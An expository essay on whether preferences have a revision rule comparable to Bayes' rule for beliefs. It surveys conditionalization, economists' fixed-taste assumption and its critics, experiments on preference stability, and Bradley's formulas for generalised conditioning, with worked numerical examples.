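# Is there a rule for changing preferences as Bayes' rule is a rule for changing beliefs?

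## What does Bayes' rule do, and what is missing for preferences?

Decision theory is the formal study of how a rational person chooses when she is unsure what will result. It explains her choices by her beliefs about how the world is and her preferences about how it should turn out. Both change over her life. Most decision theorists accept Bayes' rule as the rule for revising beliefs, but there is no agreed rule for revising preferences. Philosophers and economists have proposed several, but these answer rather different questions, and many people in both fields doubt that such a rule makes sense at all.

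### Changing a degree of belief

A degree of belief is a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that measures how strongly a person believes something. Bayesians hold that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. For example, they add up to 1 across a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities.

Suppose Ruth is wondering whether a new restaurant is good or bad. It may also be full or not on a Monday night, which makes four possibilities. The middle column shows the probability she initially gives each one.

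| Possibility | Before | After learning "full" |
|---|---|---|
| Good and full | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Good and not full | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bad and full | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Bad and not full | 0.4 | 0 |

Her degree of belief that the restaurant is good is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Her *conditional* degree of belief that it is good, given that it is full, is the share of the "full" possibilities in which it is also good: 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. On Monday she walks past and finds it full. Bayes' rule, or conditionalization, requires her to adopt that conditional number as her new plain one:

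P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) = P_old(H and E) / P_old(E)

Here H is any hypothesis and E is what she has learned. *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (Leitgeb and Pettigrew 2009) states the rule so that it applies only if she has learned E with certainty and nothing more, and her old degree of belief in E was not zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the procedure into steps. In the table, Ruth sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with E to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor (here 2.5) so that they sum to 1. "Good and full" is still three times as likely as "bad and full". The rationale is that E is true in both, so E by itself gives her no reason to favour one over the other.

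Conditionalization is distinct from Bayes' theorem, P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), though the two are easy to confuse. The theorem relates a person's degrees of belief at a single moment, and it follows from the probability laws and the definition of conditional probability. Conditionalization is a rule for changing those degrees of belief over time, and it needs a separate justification. For example, Bayesians have argued that a bookmaker could guarantee a loss for anyone who planned to update differently, and that conditionalizing maximizes the expected accuracy of one's beliefs.

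Evidence often makes nothing certain. Ruth might glimpse the room through a steamed-up window and become 80 per cent confident that it is full. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey generalised the rule for such cases. Ruth's degrees of belief conditional on "full" and on "not full" stay at 0.75 and 1/3, a condition philosophers call rigidity. She then averages them, using her new confidence in "full" and "not full" as the weights, which gives 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.67.

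### From beliefs to wants

A preference is a ranking of one alternative over another that guides choice. Decision theorists usually ask that a person's preferences be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If her preferences satisfy this and some further conditions, a theorist can represent them by utilities, numbers that are higher for outcomes she prefers. The expected utility of an act is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

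EU(act) = sum over states of P(state) × U(outcome of the act in that state)

Suppose a good dinner out is worth 10 to Ruth, a bad one −6, and an evening at home 3. Before she walked past the restaurant, going out had an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2, so she preferred to stay in. Afterwards it is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−6) = 6, so she prefers to go.

So one of her preferences has reversed, although none of her utilities has changed. Her wish to go out is a derived preference, which means that it depends on her other preferences and her beliefs. Similarly, someone who can pick one of two lottery tickets will hardly care which she gets. If she learns that the left-hand one has won, she will want it very much, though her wish to win has not changed.

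Bayes' rule already governs changes in preference that come from changes in belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes two kinds. A person may prefer fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and drop the preference when she drops the belief. Or she may hope to win a trip to Florida and hope for it less after hearing the forecast, even though the weather doesn't affect her chance of winning. Jeffrey's 1977 model covers both. In this model, a person who has learned A values any prospect X exactly as much as she used to value X together with A. The value she puts on each possible world, or complete way things might be, stays fixed.

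The wish to win the lottery may itself be derived from a wish for the things money buys. But if one keeps asking a person why she wants what she wants, she tends to reach a point where she just likes one thing better than another. A preference is basic if none of her other preferences grounds or justifies it. Basic preferences vary from person to person. One woman swims for her health, while another swims because she likes being in the water.

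The distinction between basic preferences and those justified by other preferences is natural. If no preference were basic, the chain of justifications would have to go on forever, which is more than a finite mind can store, or loop back so that a preference helped to justify itself. Some philosophers accept such loops, so this argument is not airtight. A taste for chocolate ice cream could be basic even though it would lapse in someone who thought the ice cream was poisoned, since the lapse seems to show only that the taste holds in some circumstances and not in others.

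Basic preferences seem to change too, and news can be the cause. Someone who reads that a friend has drowned may lose all pleasure in sailing without having learned anything new about sailing. What she wants has changed, but not because she learned of a better way to get something she already wanted, so conditionalization does not explain the change.

In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Wolfgang Spohn regards belief-driven preference change as well covered but calls the other kind "entirely insecure terrain". Spohn reports that most people would say basic preferences are simply given, so neither the preferences nor changes in them are rational or irrational. He disagrees but leaves the argument for another occasion. Philosophers trace this view to David Hume, whose followers hold that a preference can be criticised only for clashing with the person's other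 preferences or for resting on a false belief. Economists long worked on a similar assumption, for their own reasons.

James March (1978) drew attention to the neglect of preferences in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*. He observed that rational choice involves two guesses, one about uncertain future consequences and one about uncertain future preferences. By then, some twenty years of behavioural research on bounded rationality, the study of how people choose with limited information and limited powers of calculation, had changed how theorists treated the guess about consequences. Work on the guess about preferences had only recently begun. But forecasting preferences is only part of what one might want here. Ruth could predict correctly what she will want in ten years and still not know whether she would be right to come to want it, or what to do about it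 now.

### Three jobs for a rule

"A rule for changing preferences" could mean several things, and a case from Till Grüne-Yanoff's *Preference change and conservatism* (2011) helps distinguish them. A woman prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi to a Chinese one. Then she samples the Afghan and Chinese menus and comes to prefer the Chinese. Grüne-Yanoff stipulates that no change in her beliefs caused this.

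Her first problem is that if she keeps her other rankings, her preferences are circular, because she now prefers Afghan to Bangladeshi, Bangladeshi to Chinese and Chinese to Afghan. She can fix this by putting the Chinese restaurant first and the Bangladeshi last, by putting the Afghan first and the Chinese last, or by reversing her old order completely. An **assimilation rule** is a rule for adjusting the rest of one's preferences once some of them have changed. Formal models of preference revision are attempts to provide such a rule. They start with a consistent set of preferences, introduce a local change, and restore consistency while staying as close as possible to the original set. How far this narrows the options depends on how one measures closeness. Counting the comparisons that flip rules out the complete reversal, which flips more than necessary, but the other two orders tie.

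Such models take the woman's new liking for Chinese food as given, so they would treat her the same way if a hypnotist had planted it. They leave out a **warrant rule**, a rule for which experiences justify which changes in basic preferences. Tasting the food seems like a good reason for the change and hypnosis does not, but it is hard to turn that reaction into a principle.

There is also the **rule for choosing when change is foreseen**. Suppose the woman has not yet tried the Chinese restaurant but knows that going will change her tastes. She has to decide whether to choose by her current tastes or by the ones she will have afterwards. Spohn's example is Ulysses, who foresaw how the Sirens' song would change his wishes and took precautions before he heard it. Spohn treats this as a separate problem because one can ask how Ulysses should act without first deciding whether the change he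 foresees is reasonable. It may be no easier than the others, since on Spohn's view the standard models lack the information that an adequate rule would need.

### What Bayes' rule leaves open

Conditionalization does only one of these jobs, the assimilation of beliefs. (Expected utility theory handles choices in which a person foresees that she will learn something, and according to Spohn it handles them well.) The formula contains no warrant rule. It applies once Ruth has learned that the restaurant is full, but what she had was an experience of some shapes and noise behind a window.

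According to Miller's *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning*, a complete theory of learning from perception would take a person's old degrees of belief and an experience, and deliver her new degrees of belief. Jeffrey's version of conditionalization takes her old degrees of belief and new ones for a few propositions, but it doesn't determine which new ones an experience should produce. Miller therefore separates exogenous revisions, which experience produces before the rule applies, from endogenous revisions, which the rule then calculates. A person can go wrong at either stage, and conditionalization covers only the second.

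*The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* describes someone who looks at tea leaves and comes to believe that the stock market will soon collapse, though none of her earlier beliefs supported a collapse or suggested that tea leaves could predict one. Even if she then revises all her other beliefs correctly, the new belief is still irrational, and checking those revisions will not reveal the fault. In the traditional Bayesian picture, each experience is paired with a proposition on which any rational person should conditionalize. This would exclude the tea leaves, but the pairing is an addition to the rule.

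Sometimes it is unclear which proposition to conditionalize on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology describes a writer who has lost track of time, notices that it is dark, and thinks "now I still have two more sections to go". Her thought is about either Wednesday evening or early Thursday, depending on which it is. She cannot tell, so it is unclear whether to conditionalize on the claim about Wednesday, the claim about Thursday, or only their disjunction.

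Jeffrey's rule can leave much of a change in belief to be settled by the input. Before a woman looks at a hat, the proposition that she is hallucinating has no bearing, for her, on whether the hat is red. Once she has seen it as red, that proposition would count heavily against its being red. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argued that Jeffrey's rule cannot produce this shift, because rigidity keeps unrelated propositions unrelated. Miller defends the rule by requiring the experience to set new probabilities for combinations, such as "red and hallucinating" and "red and not hallucinating", so that the input already includes the connection between the two propositions. The defence succeeds, but Miller concedes that much of what is interesting about undermining evidence then happens before the rule is applied.

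Conditionalization also doesn't settle what degrees of belief a person should start with. After seeing a hundred ravens, all black, most people would be more confident that the next one will be black. But someone with odd enough initial degrees of belief could conditionalize on the same hundred ravens and become less confident. Subjective Bayesians accept this, since they permit any initial degrees of belief that obey the probability laws and any other consistency requirements. Objective Bayesians add further constraints, which are controversial.

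Bayes' rule does not determine which experiences justify which new beliefs, so preferences do not lack a comparable rule merely because nobody can state which experiences justify which new wants. The difference between beliefs and preferences is smaller than it looks, though I would not say it disappears.

We can check beliefs against the facts as well as against Bayes' rule. We can compare a belief about the stock market with what the market does, which is why hardly anyone defends using tea leaves to predict it. A woman who sees a white hat under a red lamp and takes it for red has made a mistake. When a diner comes to prefer Chinese food to Afghan, it is much less clear what she could be mistaken about.

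## Why did economists take preferences as given?

Most economic models take people's tastes as already formed, so they don't explain why a diner comes to prefer Chinese food to Afghan. Economists call preferences exogenous when nothing that happens in the model affects them, and endogenous when the choices, experiences or institutions in the model help to shape them. An exogenous preference could still change, as when a modeller stipulates that people eat less meat after fifty. But economists usually treat "exogenous" and "fixed" as synonyms, and so does the legal scholar Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*.

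People in such models can still change their derived preferences when they learn something. Only their ranking of the outcomes themselves has to stay the same.

### What the assumption is good for

Milton Friedman defended taking preferences as given as a division of labour, in which psychologists study how people form their wants and economists work out what follows from those wants. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, also discusses a more ambitious defence that Robert Michael and Gary Becker gave in 1973. They argued that no social science had a well-developed theory of how preferences form, so an economist who allowed preferences to change could explain any observation by supposing that they had changed, and would learn nothing about why.

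Suppose the price of coffee rises by a fifth and a household buys more of it. If an economist assumes that the household's tastes are fixed, she has to look for another cause. Perhaps its income rose, the price of tea rose even more, or a newspaper reported that coffee protects the liver. She can check each of these, and may find that none of them happened. If she allows tastes to change, she can say without checking anything that the household has come to like coffee more, and she could have explained a fall in purchases just as easily by saying that it had come to like coffee less.

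Even an exact law of taste change might not restore prediction. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen raised this worry in 1950, and Day, in *On Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, shows how it can come true. In one of Day's examples a person divides her income between two goods, and her liking for one of them depends on how much of it she had last time. Up to half her income, having more of it makes her like it better next time. Beyond that, having more puts her off. If s is the share of her income that she spends on it, then with both prices set to 1,

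s_next = r × s × (1 − s)

where r grows with the square of her income. When r lies between 1 and 2, her spending settles at a steady level. When r lies between about 3.57 and 4, it can jump about forever without repeating itself, although she chooses what she most prefers every time. An economist who knew the rule would still lose track of her, because a tiny error in measuring today's share soon grows into a large one.

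Fixed preferences also give economists a standard for judging policies. If a resident ranks her town with a tram above her town without one, building the tram makes her better off by her own standard. But suppose she opposes the tram now and would love it after riding it for a year. Her two rankings conflict, so an economist who judges the tram only by her preferences can't say whether to build it. Bowles (1998) concludes in *Endogenous Preferences* that if policies affect preferences, economists who ignore this can neither predict the policies' results accurately nor evaluate them coherently.

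All of this makes the assumption useful, which was enough for Friedman, who judged models by their predictions and not by the realism of their assumptions. Becker eventually came much closer to claiming that the assumption is true.

### Stigler and Becker's argument

People usually take the maxim that there is no disputing about tastes to mean that an argument must stop once it reaches a difference in taste. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed instead that there is nothing to dispute, because tastes hardly change and hardly differ between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. If they were right, a rule for changing basic preferences would have little to apply to.

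They admitted that they could not prove this directly. They offered it as a strategy for research and asked readers to judge it by its results. Their main device was to redescribe what people want. On their account a household does not want most market goods for their own sake. It combines goods with time and skill to produce the things it does want, which they called commodities:

utility = U(Z₁, Z₂, …), where each Z = f(goods, time, skills)

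The commodities a household produces for itself are not sold in shops, so they have no market price. Each has a shadow price, which is what it costs the household to produce one more unit. Shadow prices can change while shop prices and tastes stay the same.

Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that listening builds skill, so he gets more appreciation from an hour at a concert than he used to. Because the same appreciation now takes him less time, he consumes more of it. They expected the effect to be stronger in the young, who have more years left to enjoy the skill.

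Heroin is the reverse case. The commodity is euphoria, and each use runs down what Stigler and Becker called "euphoric capital", so later doses yield less. Suppose a dose costs 20 and gives a new user 10 units of euphoria, but gives her only 5 after long use. The price of a unit of euphoria has then doubled, from 2 to 4. How much heroin she now uses depends on how sensitive her demand for euphoria is to its price.

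| | Euphoria per dose | Price of a unit of euphoria | Euphoria she chooses | Doses she takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 10 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| After long use, demand insensitive to price | 5 | 4 | 8 | 1.6 |
| After long use, demand sensitive to price | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |

If her demand for euphoria is insensitive to its price, she ends up with less euphoria and takes more heroin to get it. An observer would probably say that she has developed a craving. Stigler and Becker would say that she wants euphoria exactly as she always did, but now needs more heroin to get the same amount. They held that heroin is addictive because demand for euphoria was insensitive to price in the first place, whereas most people think that addiction makes demand insensitive.

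Researchers can test some of this account's implications. A tax on a harmfully addictive good should barely reduce addicts' use and mostly take their money, while a tax on a beneficially addictive good should reduce use a good deal. It is harder to accept the implication that someone who correctly foresees all the harm and takes heroin anyway is better off than if somebody had stopped her.

Fashion seems harder to explain without a change in preferences, since people want the same jacket with shoulder pads in one year and not in another. Stigler and Becker answered that the buyer wants social distinction, which she gets by spotting early what others will soon approve of. Once everybody has the jacket, it no longer sets her apart, so she stops wearing it, though she wants distinction as much as before.

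Stigler and Becker wrote a person's distinction as R = D + h, where D comes from her social surroundings and h from her own efforts. Suppose D is 60 and h is 40, and a rise in income leads her to want 110 units of distinction instead of 100. If her surroundings stay the same, she has to raise h from 40 to 50, a 25% increase, to get 10% more distinction. This would explain why people spend disproportionately on fashion as they get richer. If everyone's income rises, her neighbours spend more too, which lowers her D and leads her to spend even more. Stigler and Becker therefore expected people in rich countries to be more interested in fashion than people in poor ones, even if both had the same tastes. They also expected to find fashion in things that other people see and that wear out fairly soon, such as clothes, and not in car pistons.

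Stigler and Becker treated advertising as a change in information, which alters how much of some commodity a buyer thinks she gets from a product. For example, someone who doesn't know whether a berry is poisonous will not treat it as food, but she may start eating it if she reads that it contains vitamin C. Stigler and Becker allowed this knowledge to be "real or fancied", which makes their account easier to apply but also harder to refute.

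They objected that explaining behavior by changes in taste gives an analyst "endless degrees of freedom". An explanation based on prices and incomes has to be consistent with the rest of economic theory, including the law that people buy less of a thing as its price rises.

### Are fixed tastes any less arbitrary?

Critics replied that Stigler and Becker had only moved the freedom elsewhere. Nobody can observe a stock of euphoric capital or the amount of relaxation that a concert produces. Jacobs quotes Tyler Cowen's 1989 remark that it makes little difference whether we suppose that listening changes music's power to relax a person or changes her taste for music. Joel Sobel added in 2005 that the modeller can freely choose the commodities, the skill levels and the functions that connect them. Jacobs concludes that the approach is practically irrefutable, which was Stigler and Becker's own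 objection to changing tastes. This seems too harsh on the heroin model, because its prediction about taxes could turn out to be false once somebody has fixed the functions. It is a fair criticism of the general claim that some model of this kind will always be available.

Bradley (2009) made a similar point about beliefs in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*. An economist who keeps tastes fixed may have to suppose that people's underlying beliefs have changed, with no more evidence for that than for a change of taste.

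Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, ask what it would take to treat every change of taste as a change of information. A theorist would have to describe the alternatives very finely, so that "a glass of wine" became a gamble over many detailed outcomes that the drinker could learn about. Twenty yes-or-no features already give more than a million such outcomes, and the drinker would need preferences and probabilities for all of them. She would also need to have given some probability in advance to every outcome that later mattered to her, so she could never discover one she had not thought of.

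Some ordinary behaviour fits this picture badly. People go back and forth between preferences as their surroundings change, but a Bayesian learner keeps ruling possibilities out and does not get them back. Or take a man fighting an alcohol addiction who refuses to enter a bar, because he expects that the sight of the wine will reverse his preference against drinking. If his preferences over whole courses of events were fixed and he only ever gained information, he would have no reason to guard against his own later choice. Dietrich and List conclude that the theory could keep its simple assumption about tastes only by attributing an implausibly complicated mind to the person. (In their own model, preferences vary with the properties of the options that happen to move her at the time.)

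These arguments are objections to explaining everything by information. They are weaker against the heroin model, because euphoric capital is not a belief and a modeller can assume that it recovers after a period of abstinence.

In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, Dietrich and List (2011) grant that the standard picture is elegant and parsimonious but give examples that it handles awkwardly. A businessman survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. Someone with racist preferences gives them up after becoming close to a neighbour of another race. An ageing person's body changes, and her way of life changes with it. Ageing is the most convincing example, because a change in someone's hormones doesn't teach her anything. The other two people may have changed because they learned something. Racist preferences often rest on false beliefs, which a friendship can correct,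 and the businessman may have learned how suddenly a life can end.

Critics can make a similar argument about drugs. If preferences are states of the brain, then anything that alters the relevant parts of the brain can alter preferences. Heroin alters the brain, and so do puberty and pregnancy in healthy people. It would be surprising if all of these left every basic preference unchanged. Still, we can know that heroin has changed someone's brain without knowing whether it strengthened her wish for euphoria or weakened her capacity to feel it, and Stigler and Becker proposed more or less the second. The argument also doesn't apply to economists who use "preference" only to summarize what people choose.

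### How the defenders replied

If addicts are maximizing their utility, they ought to be content with their addiction. Several economists objected that many are not, since some check themselves into clinics. According to Jacobs, Becker answered in 1992 that an addict may have chosen well given what she knew at the start, but lost a gamble because she could not tell how addictive one more dose would be. Becker and Kevin Murphy also pointed out that the share of Americans who smoked fell after the evidence on health became widely known, as one would expect if even addicts respond to information. British consumption data suggest that people foresee their own habits, but American data suggest that they don't.

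Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, grouped the effects of a person's past and of the people around her into two stocks, personal capital and social capital. Her utility is U(x, S), where x is what she consumes and S is her stocks. The function U never changes, but holding S at its present value gives her present ranking of goods, which can change whenever S does. A critic may call that a change of preference rather than a change of capital, but would predict the same purchases as Becker.

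So the dispute is partly about words, as Jacobs also says. Becker's later version keeps preferences fixed, but only because it no longer excludes what most people would call a change of taste. Hill quotes another legal scholar, Brett McDonnell, as saying that even some of the firmest defenders of exogenous preferences grant that the assumption is false in important cases. Moving tastes into S also doesn't show whether a change of taste is warranted. If a hypnotist has made the diner like Chinese food, she won't learn whether she has any reason to keep liking it by being told that her capital has changed.

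### Markets that shape their customers

Bowles objected to the assumption for a different reason. Economists study markets, firms and governments, and these institutions affect what people come to want. A shopper at a fruit stall deals briefly with a stranger, while someone who works for the same firm all her life deals for decades with people whose character matters to her. Bowles thought these settings would encourage different habits and values, which people would carry into the rest of their lives.

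A person may bargain hard in a market and share generously at home with the same preferences, because the rewards differ. Bowles therefore says preferences have changed only if the change lasts and affects what people do in situations unlike the one that produced it. One experiment he cites comes close to meeting this standard. In 1965 Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks for less than four hours, then asked them about matters nobody had mentioned, including family life. The tasks shifted their answers on how to organize a work group and on abstract values concerning the individual and society. But people answered the questionnaire the same day, so the shifts may not have lasted.

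Bowles also built a simple model of how a trait can spread without being to anyone's advantage. A share p of the population has trait x and the rest have trait y. People pick up a trait partly because it pays and partly because it is common. The mixture stops changing when the two influences cancel out:

α × σ × (p − k) / (1 − α) = payoff to y − payoff to x

Here α is the weight of conformity relative to payoff, σ is the strength of the conformist pull, and k is the share at which conformity favours neither trait. With α = 0.5, σ = 1 and k = 0.5, the share of the population with trait x can stay at 80 per cent even though trait y's payoff is 0.3 higher. Economic institutions affect the outcome by changing who meets whom, each trait's payoff, and who becomes a teacher or other role model for the young.

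Bowles distinguished five ways in which institutions might shape preferences, but admitted that there was evidence to convince a confirmed sceptic for only a few of them. For example, people choose differently when the same options come to them through a market, but he knew of no evidence that they keep choosing that way after the market setting is gone. In *Endogenous Social Preferences*, Carpenter (2005) later tested some of these ideas in an experiment. People were less socially minded in more anonymous settings. Competition encouraged opportunism, and the market institution itself also made participants care less about others.

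Bowles uses "preference" for any lasting trait that helps explain what a person does, including habits and ways of seeing a situation. Some of the changes he describes would therefore not count as changes in a person's basic preference ranking. A worker who has learned to distrust strangers, for example, may want the same things as before but expect worse of people.

### Do basic preferences move?

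Suppose a man buys tea on Monday and coffee on Friday at the same prices. He may have come to prefer coffee, but he may also have read something about tea, wanted a change, or bought coffee by mistake. Jacobs explains that, in general, economists have to assume that people choose consistently in order to test whether their preferences are stable, and have to assume that preferences are stable in order to test for consistency. Laboratory experiments find many inconsistent choices, while records of what people buy over the years show few. But most people's incomes rose steadily over those years, so they had little opportunity to contradict their earlier choices.

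Economists have also looked for habits in what households buy. In a typical model, past consumption adds to a habit stock, and a larger stock reduces the satisfaction a person gets from a given amount of consumption today. Studies in several countries found such effects, though some careful ones did not. Even a clear effect would leave the main question open, because Becker includes things like a habit stock in S.

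Researchers can learn more if they also ask people about their beliefs, as Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel did in *Depression Babies* (2011). They used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 and calculated the stock returns each person had lived through, giving recent years more weight. They then compared people with different histories, controlling for age, survey year and household characteristics such as income. Those who had lived through low returns said they were less willing to take financial risks. They were also less likely to own stocks, and those who owned some invested a smaller share of their money in them.

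This looks like a taste for risk that depends on experience, but the same people were also more pessimistic about future returns, and someone who expects stocks to do badly will avoid them whatever her attitude to risk. Her pessimism is odd too, because the returns of the 1930s are in the public record and are equally good evidence about the stock market whether or not she was alive at the time. The study shows that experience has a lasting influence on financial choices, beyond what textbook Bayesian updating would allow, but it is unclear how much of that influence works through basic preferences.

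Psychologists and economists have also measured the same people's attitudes to risk more than once. Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch's review *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (2018) describes risk preference as a moderately stable trait. Willingness to take risks tends to fall with age, and shocks such as economic crises and natural disasters can change it, although studies of disasters disagree about the direction. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* (Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues, 2025) pooled more than 350 measures from nearly 580,000 respondents. People's descriptions of how willing they are to take risks, and how often they take them, were more stable than their choices in tasks such as lotteries. The different measures also agreed poorly with one another.

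People's lottery choices change a great deal, but much of this change is probably noise. A person who is almost indifferent between two gambles, or isn't paying much attention, can easily choose differently next time even if their attitude to risk hasn't changed. The measures of risk attitude also agree poorly with each other, so a researcher who finds a change in one of them can't be sure that it is a change in attitude to risk.

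Noise also misled psychologists for half a century in research on whether choosing changes preferences. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products such as toasters, let each choose one of two to keep, and then asked them to rate the products again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one. Psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes what people like. They usually explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash with one another or with one's actions, which a person can relieve by deciding that she likes what she chose.

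Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that this design produces the effect even if nobody's tastes change. Suppose a woman rates a toaster and a radio at 6 each, but ratings are imprecise and her real liking is 7 for the toaster and 5 for the radio. Offered the two, she will probably take the toaster. If her second ratings are accurate, the toaster rises to 7 and the radio falls to 5, and the choice seems to have created a gap of 2. A woman who really preferred the radio would probably take it and produce the same gap in its favor. In both cases, the choice reflects a preference that already existed. Chen and Risen proved this under general conditions and then had some participants rate the items twice before choosing. The gap still appeared, although the choice came too late to affect either rating.

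Later researchers corrected for this. One method is to subtract the gap found when both ratings come before the choice. Another is to ensure that the choice cannot reflect any existing preference. Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan did this in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010) by telling people that they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed up too briefly to see, when no destinations had appeared. Afterwards people gave a higher rating than before to the destination they thought they had chosen. This did not happen when a computer had made the choice. Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman combined some forty studies with corrected designs in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (2021) and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium.

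Choosing something seems to make people rate it more highly, and this is probably the best experimental evidence against perfectly fixed tastes. But a change of belief could explain the higher rating. Someone who thinks she picked Greece over Thailand may suppose she had a reason, and rate Greece more highly because she thinks she has learned something about her own tastes.

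## Is there a Bayesian rule for revising preferences?

The closest counterpart of Bayes' rule yet proposed for preferences is a formula that Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, built from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. Given a person's old beliefs and preferences and a change in some of them, the formula is used to calculate the rest of her new beliefs and preferences. The main rival comes from logic, where Sven Ove Hansson proposed that someone who changes her mind about a single comparison should make the smallest adjustment that leaves her whole ranking consistent.

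### How welcome the news would be

In Jeffrey's theory people have both beliefs and preferences about propositions, such as "it will be sunny tomorrow". The desirability of a proposition X, written v(X), measures how welcome the news would be that X is true. If X and Y cannot both be true, then

v(X or Y) = [v(X) × p(X) + v(Y) × p(Y)] / p(X or Y)

where p is the person's degree of belief. So the desirability of a proposition is the average over the ways it could come true, with the likelier ways counting for more. The news that one has won either £10 or £1,000 is not very exciting if the £10 is far more likely.

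Let T be a proposition that is certain to be true, such as "it will rain or not rain". T is no news to anyone, so theorists usually set its desirability, v(T), at 0. Good news then has positive desirability and bad news has negative desirability.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.5 chance of sun tomorrow and a 0.2 chance that her friends will arrange a picnic, and that the two are independent. She values the four possibilities like this:

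| | Sun | No sun |
|---|---|---|
| Picnic | 7 | −1 |
| No picnic | 0.75 | −2.25 |

By the axiom, news of sun is worth 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 2 to her, and news of a picnic is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−1) = 3. News of both is worth 7, which is more than 2 + 3, because sun makes a picnic better. To measure what a picnic is worth to her on the supposition that it will be sunny, Bradley defines conditional desirability:

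v(X | A) = v(AX) − v(A) + v(T)

Here AX means that A and X are both true. Given sun, a picnic is worth 7 − 2 + 0 = 5. Hearing about the sun (2) and then about the picnic (5) is worth as much as hearing about both at once (7). If the totals differed and she were willing to trade at these values, someone could make money by selling her the two together and buying them back separately, or the reverse. Bradley admits that this argument is rough, because sunshine can't be bought or sold.

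Jeffrey himself used v(AX) and subtracted nothing. Both definitions give the same rankings, because the subtraction lowers every X by the same amount, so a person's preferences cannot show which definition is right. Bradley thinks that his fits the idea of news better. If the woman already knows that it will be sunny, being told so again is worth nothing to her. On Bradley's definition v(sun | sun) is 0, and on Jeffrey's it is 2. (The difference also matters to David Lewis's argument that desires are not beliefs about what is desirable, which, as *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* explains, assumes that a proposition's desirability does not depend on whether it is true.)

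### Three kinds of conditioning

A dinner guest would rather bring white wine than red if her hosts are serving fish, and red if they are serving meat. She phones them and learns that it is fish. As long as the call affects her only through what she learned, she should now simply prefer to bring white. Bradley calls this classical conditioning. If q stands for her new degrees of belief and w for her new desirabilities, then on learning A,

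q(X) = p(X | A) and w(X) = v(X | A)

Jeffrey conditioning covers evidence that leaves a person unsure. Suppose a forecast raises the picnic woman's confidence in sun from 0.5 to 0.8. "Sun" and "no sun" form a partition, which is a set of propositions exactly one of which is true. News of sun was worth 2 to her and news of no sun −2. Bradley assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the gap of 4 between them, since it tells her only how likely each is. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the members of the partition, then

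w(X) = sum of v(XAᵢ) × q(Aᵢ | X), minus k

where k = sum of v(Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ), minus v(T)

The number k measures how much better the world looks than before. Here k is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2. The picnic is now worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−1) − 1.2 = 4.2, up from 3, because it would probably be sunny. News of sun is worth only 0.8, down from 2, because she already expects it.

Neither of these rules allows for a change in taste. Generalised conditioning does, because it lets the desirabilities of the partition's members change from v(Aᵢ) to w(Aᵢ) for any reason:

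q(X) = sum of p(X | Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ)

w(X) = sum of [v(XAᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × q(Aᵢ | X)

The formula for q is Jeffrey's rule for beliefs. The formula for w starts with the old desirability of each way X could be true, adds the change in Aᵢ's desirability, and averages the results using the new probabilities. T must keep its old value, so the average of the new w(Aᵢ), weighted by their new probabilities, must equal v(T).

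In the paper on Becker's theory of fixed tastes, Bradley separates the three models by what each allows to change:

| | Information | Prior beliefs | Fundamental desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Can change | Fixed | Fixed |
| Jeffrey conditioning | Can change | Can change | Fixed |
| Generalised conditioning | Can change | Can change | Can change |

### When tastes swap

Bradley's 2007 paper concentrates on changes that begin with beliefs. Bradley's *Preference Kinematics* (2009) extends the model to changes that begin with desires. In a simple example, a diner thinks she is equally likely to end up at a harbour restaurant or a grill. The harbour restaurant serves fish with probability 0.9 and the grill with probability 0.1, and otherwise they serve meat. She values fish at 2 and meat at −2, and cares about nothing else. The harbour restaurant is therefore worth 0.9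 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6 to her, and the grill −1.6.

Now her tastes swap, so that fish is worth −2 and meat 2. Her beliefs stay the same, which reduces the formula for w to

w(X) = v(X) + sum of [w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p(Aᵢ | X)

Fish has lost 4 and meat has gained 4, so the new values are

harbour: 1.6 − 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = −1.6

grill: −1.6 − 4 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.9 = 1.6

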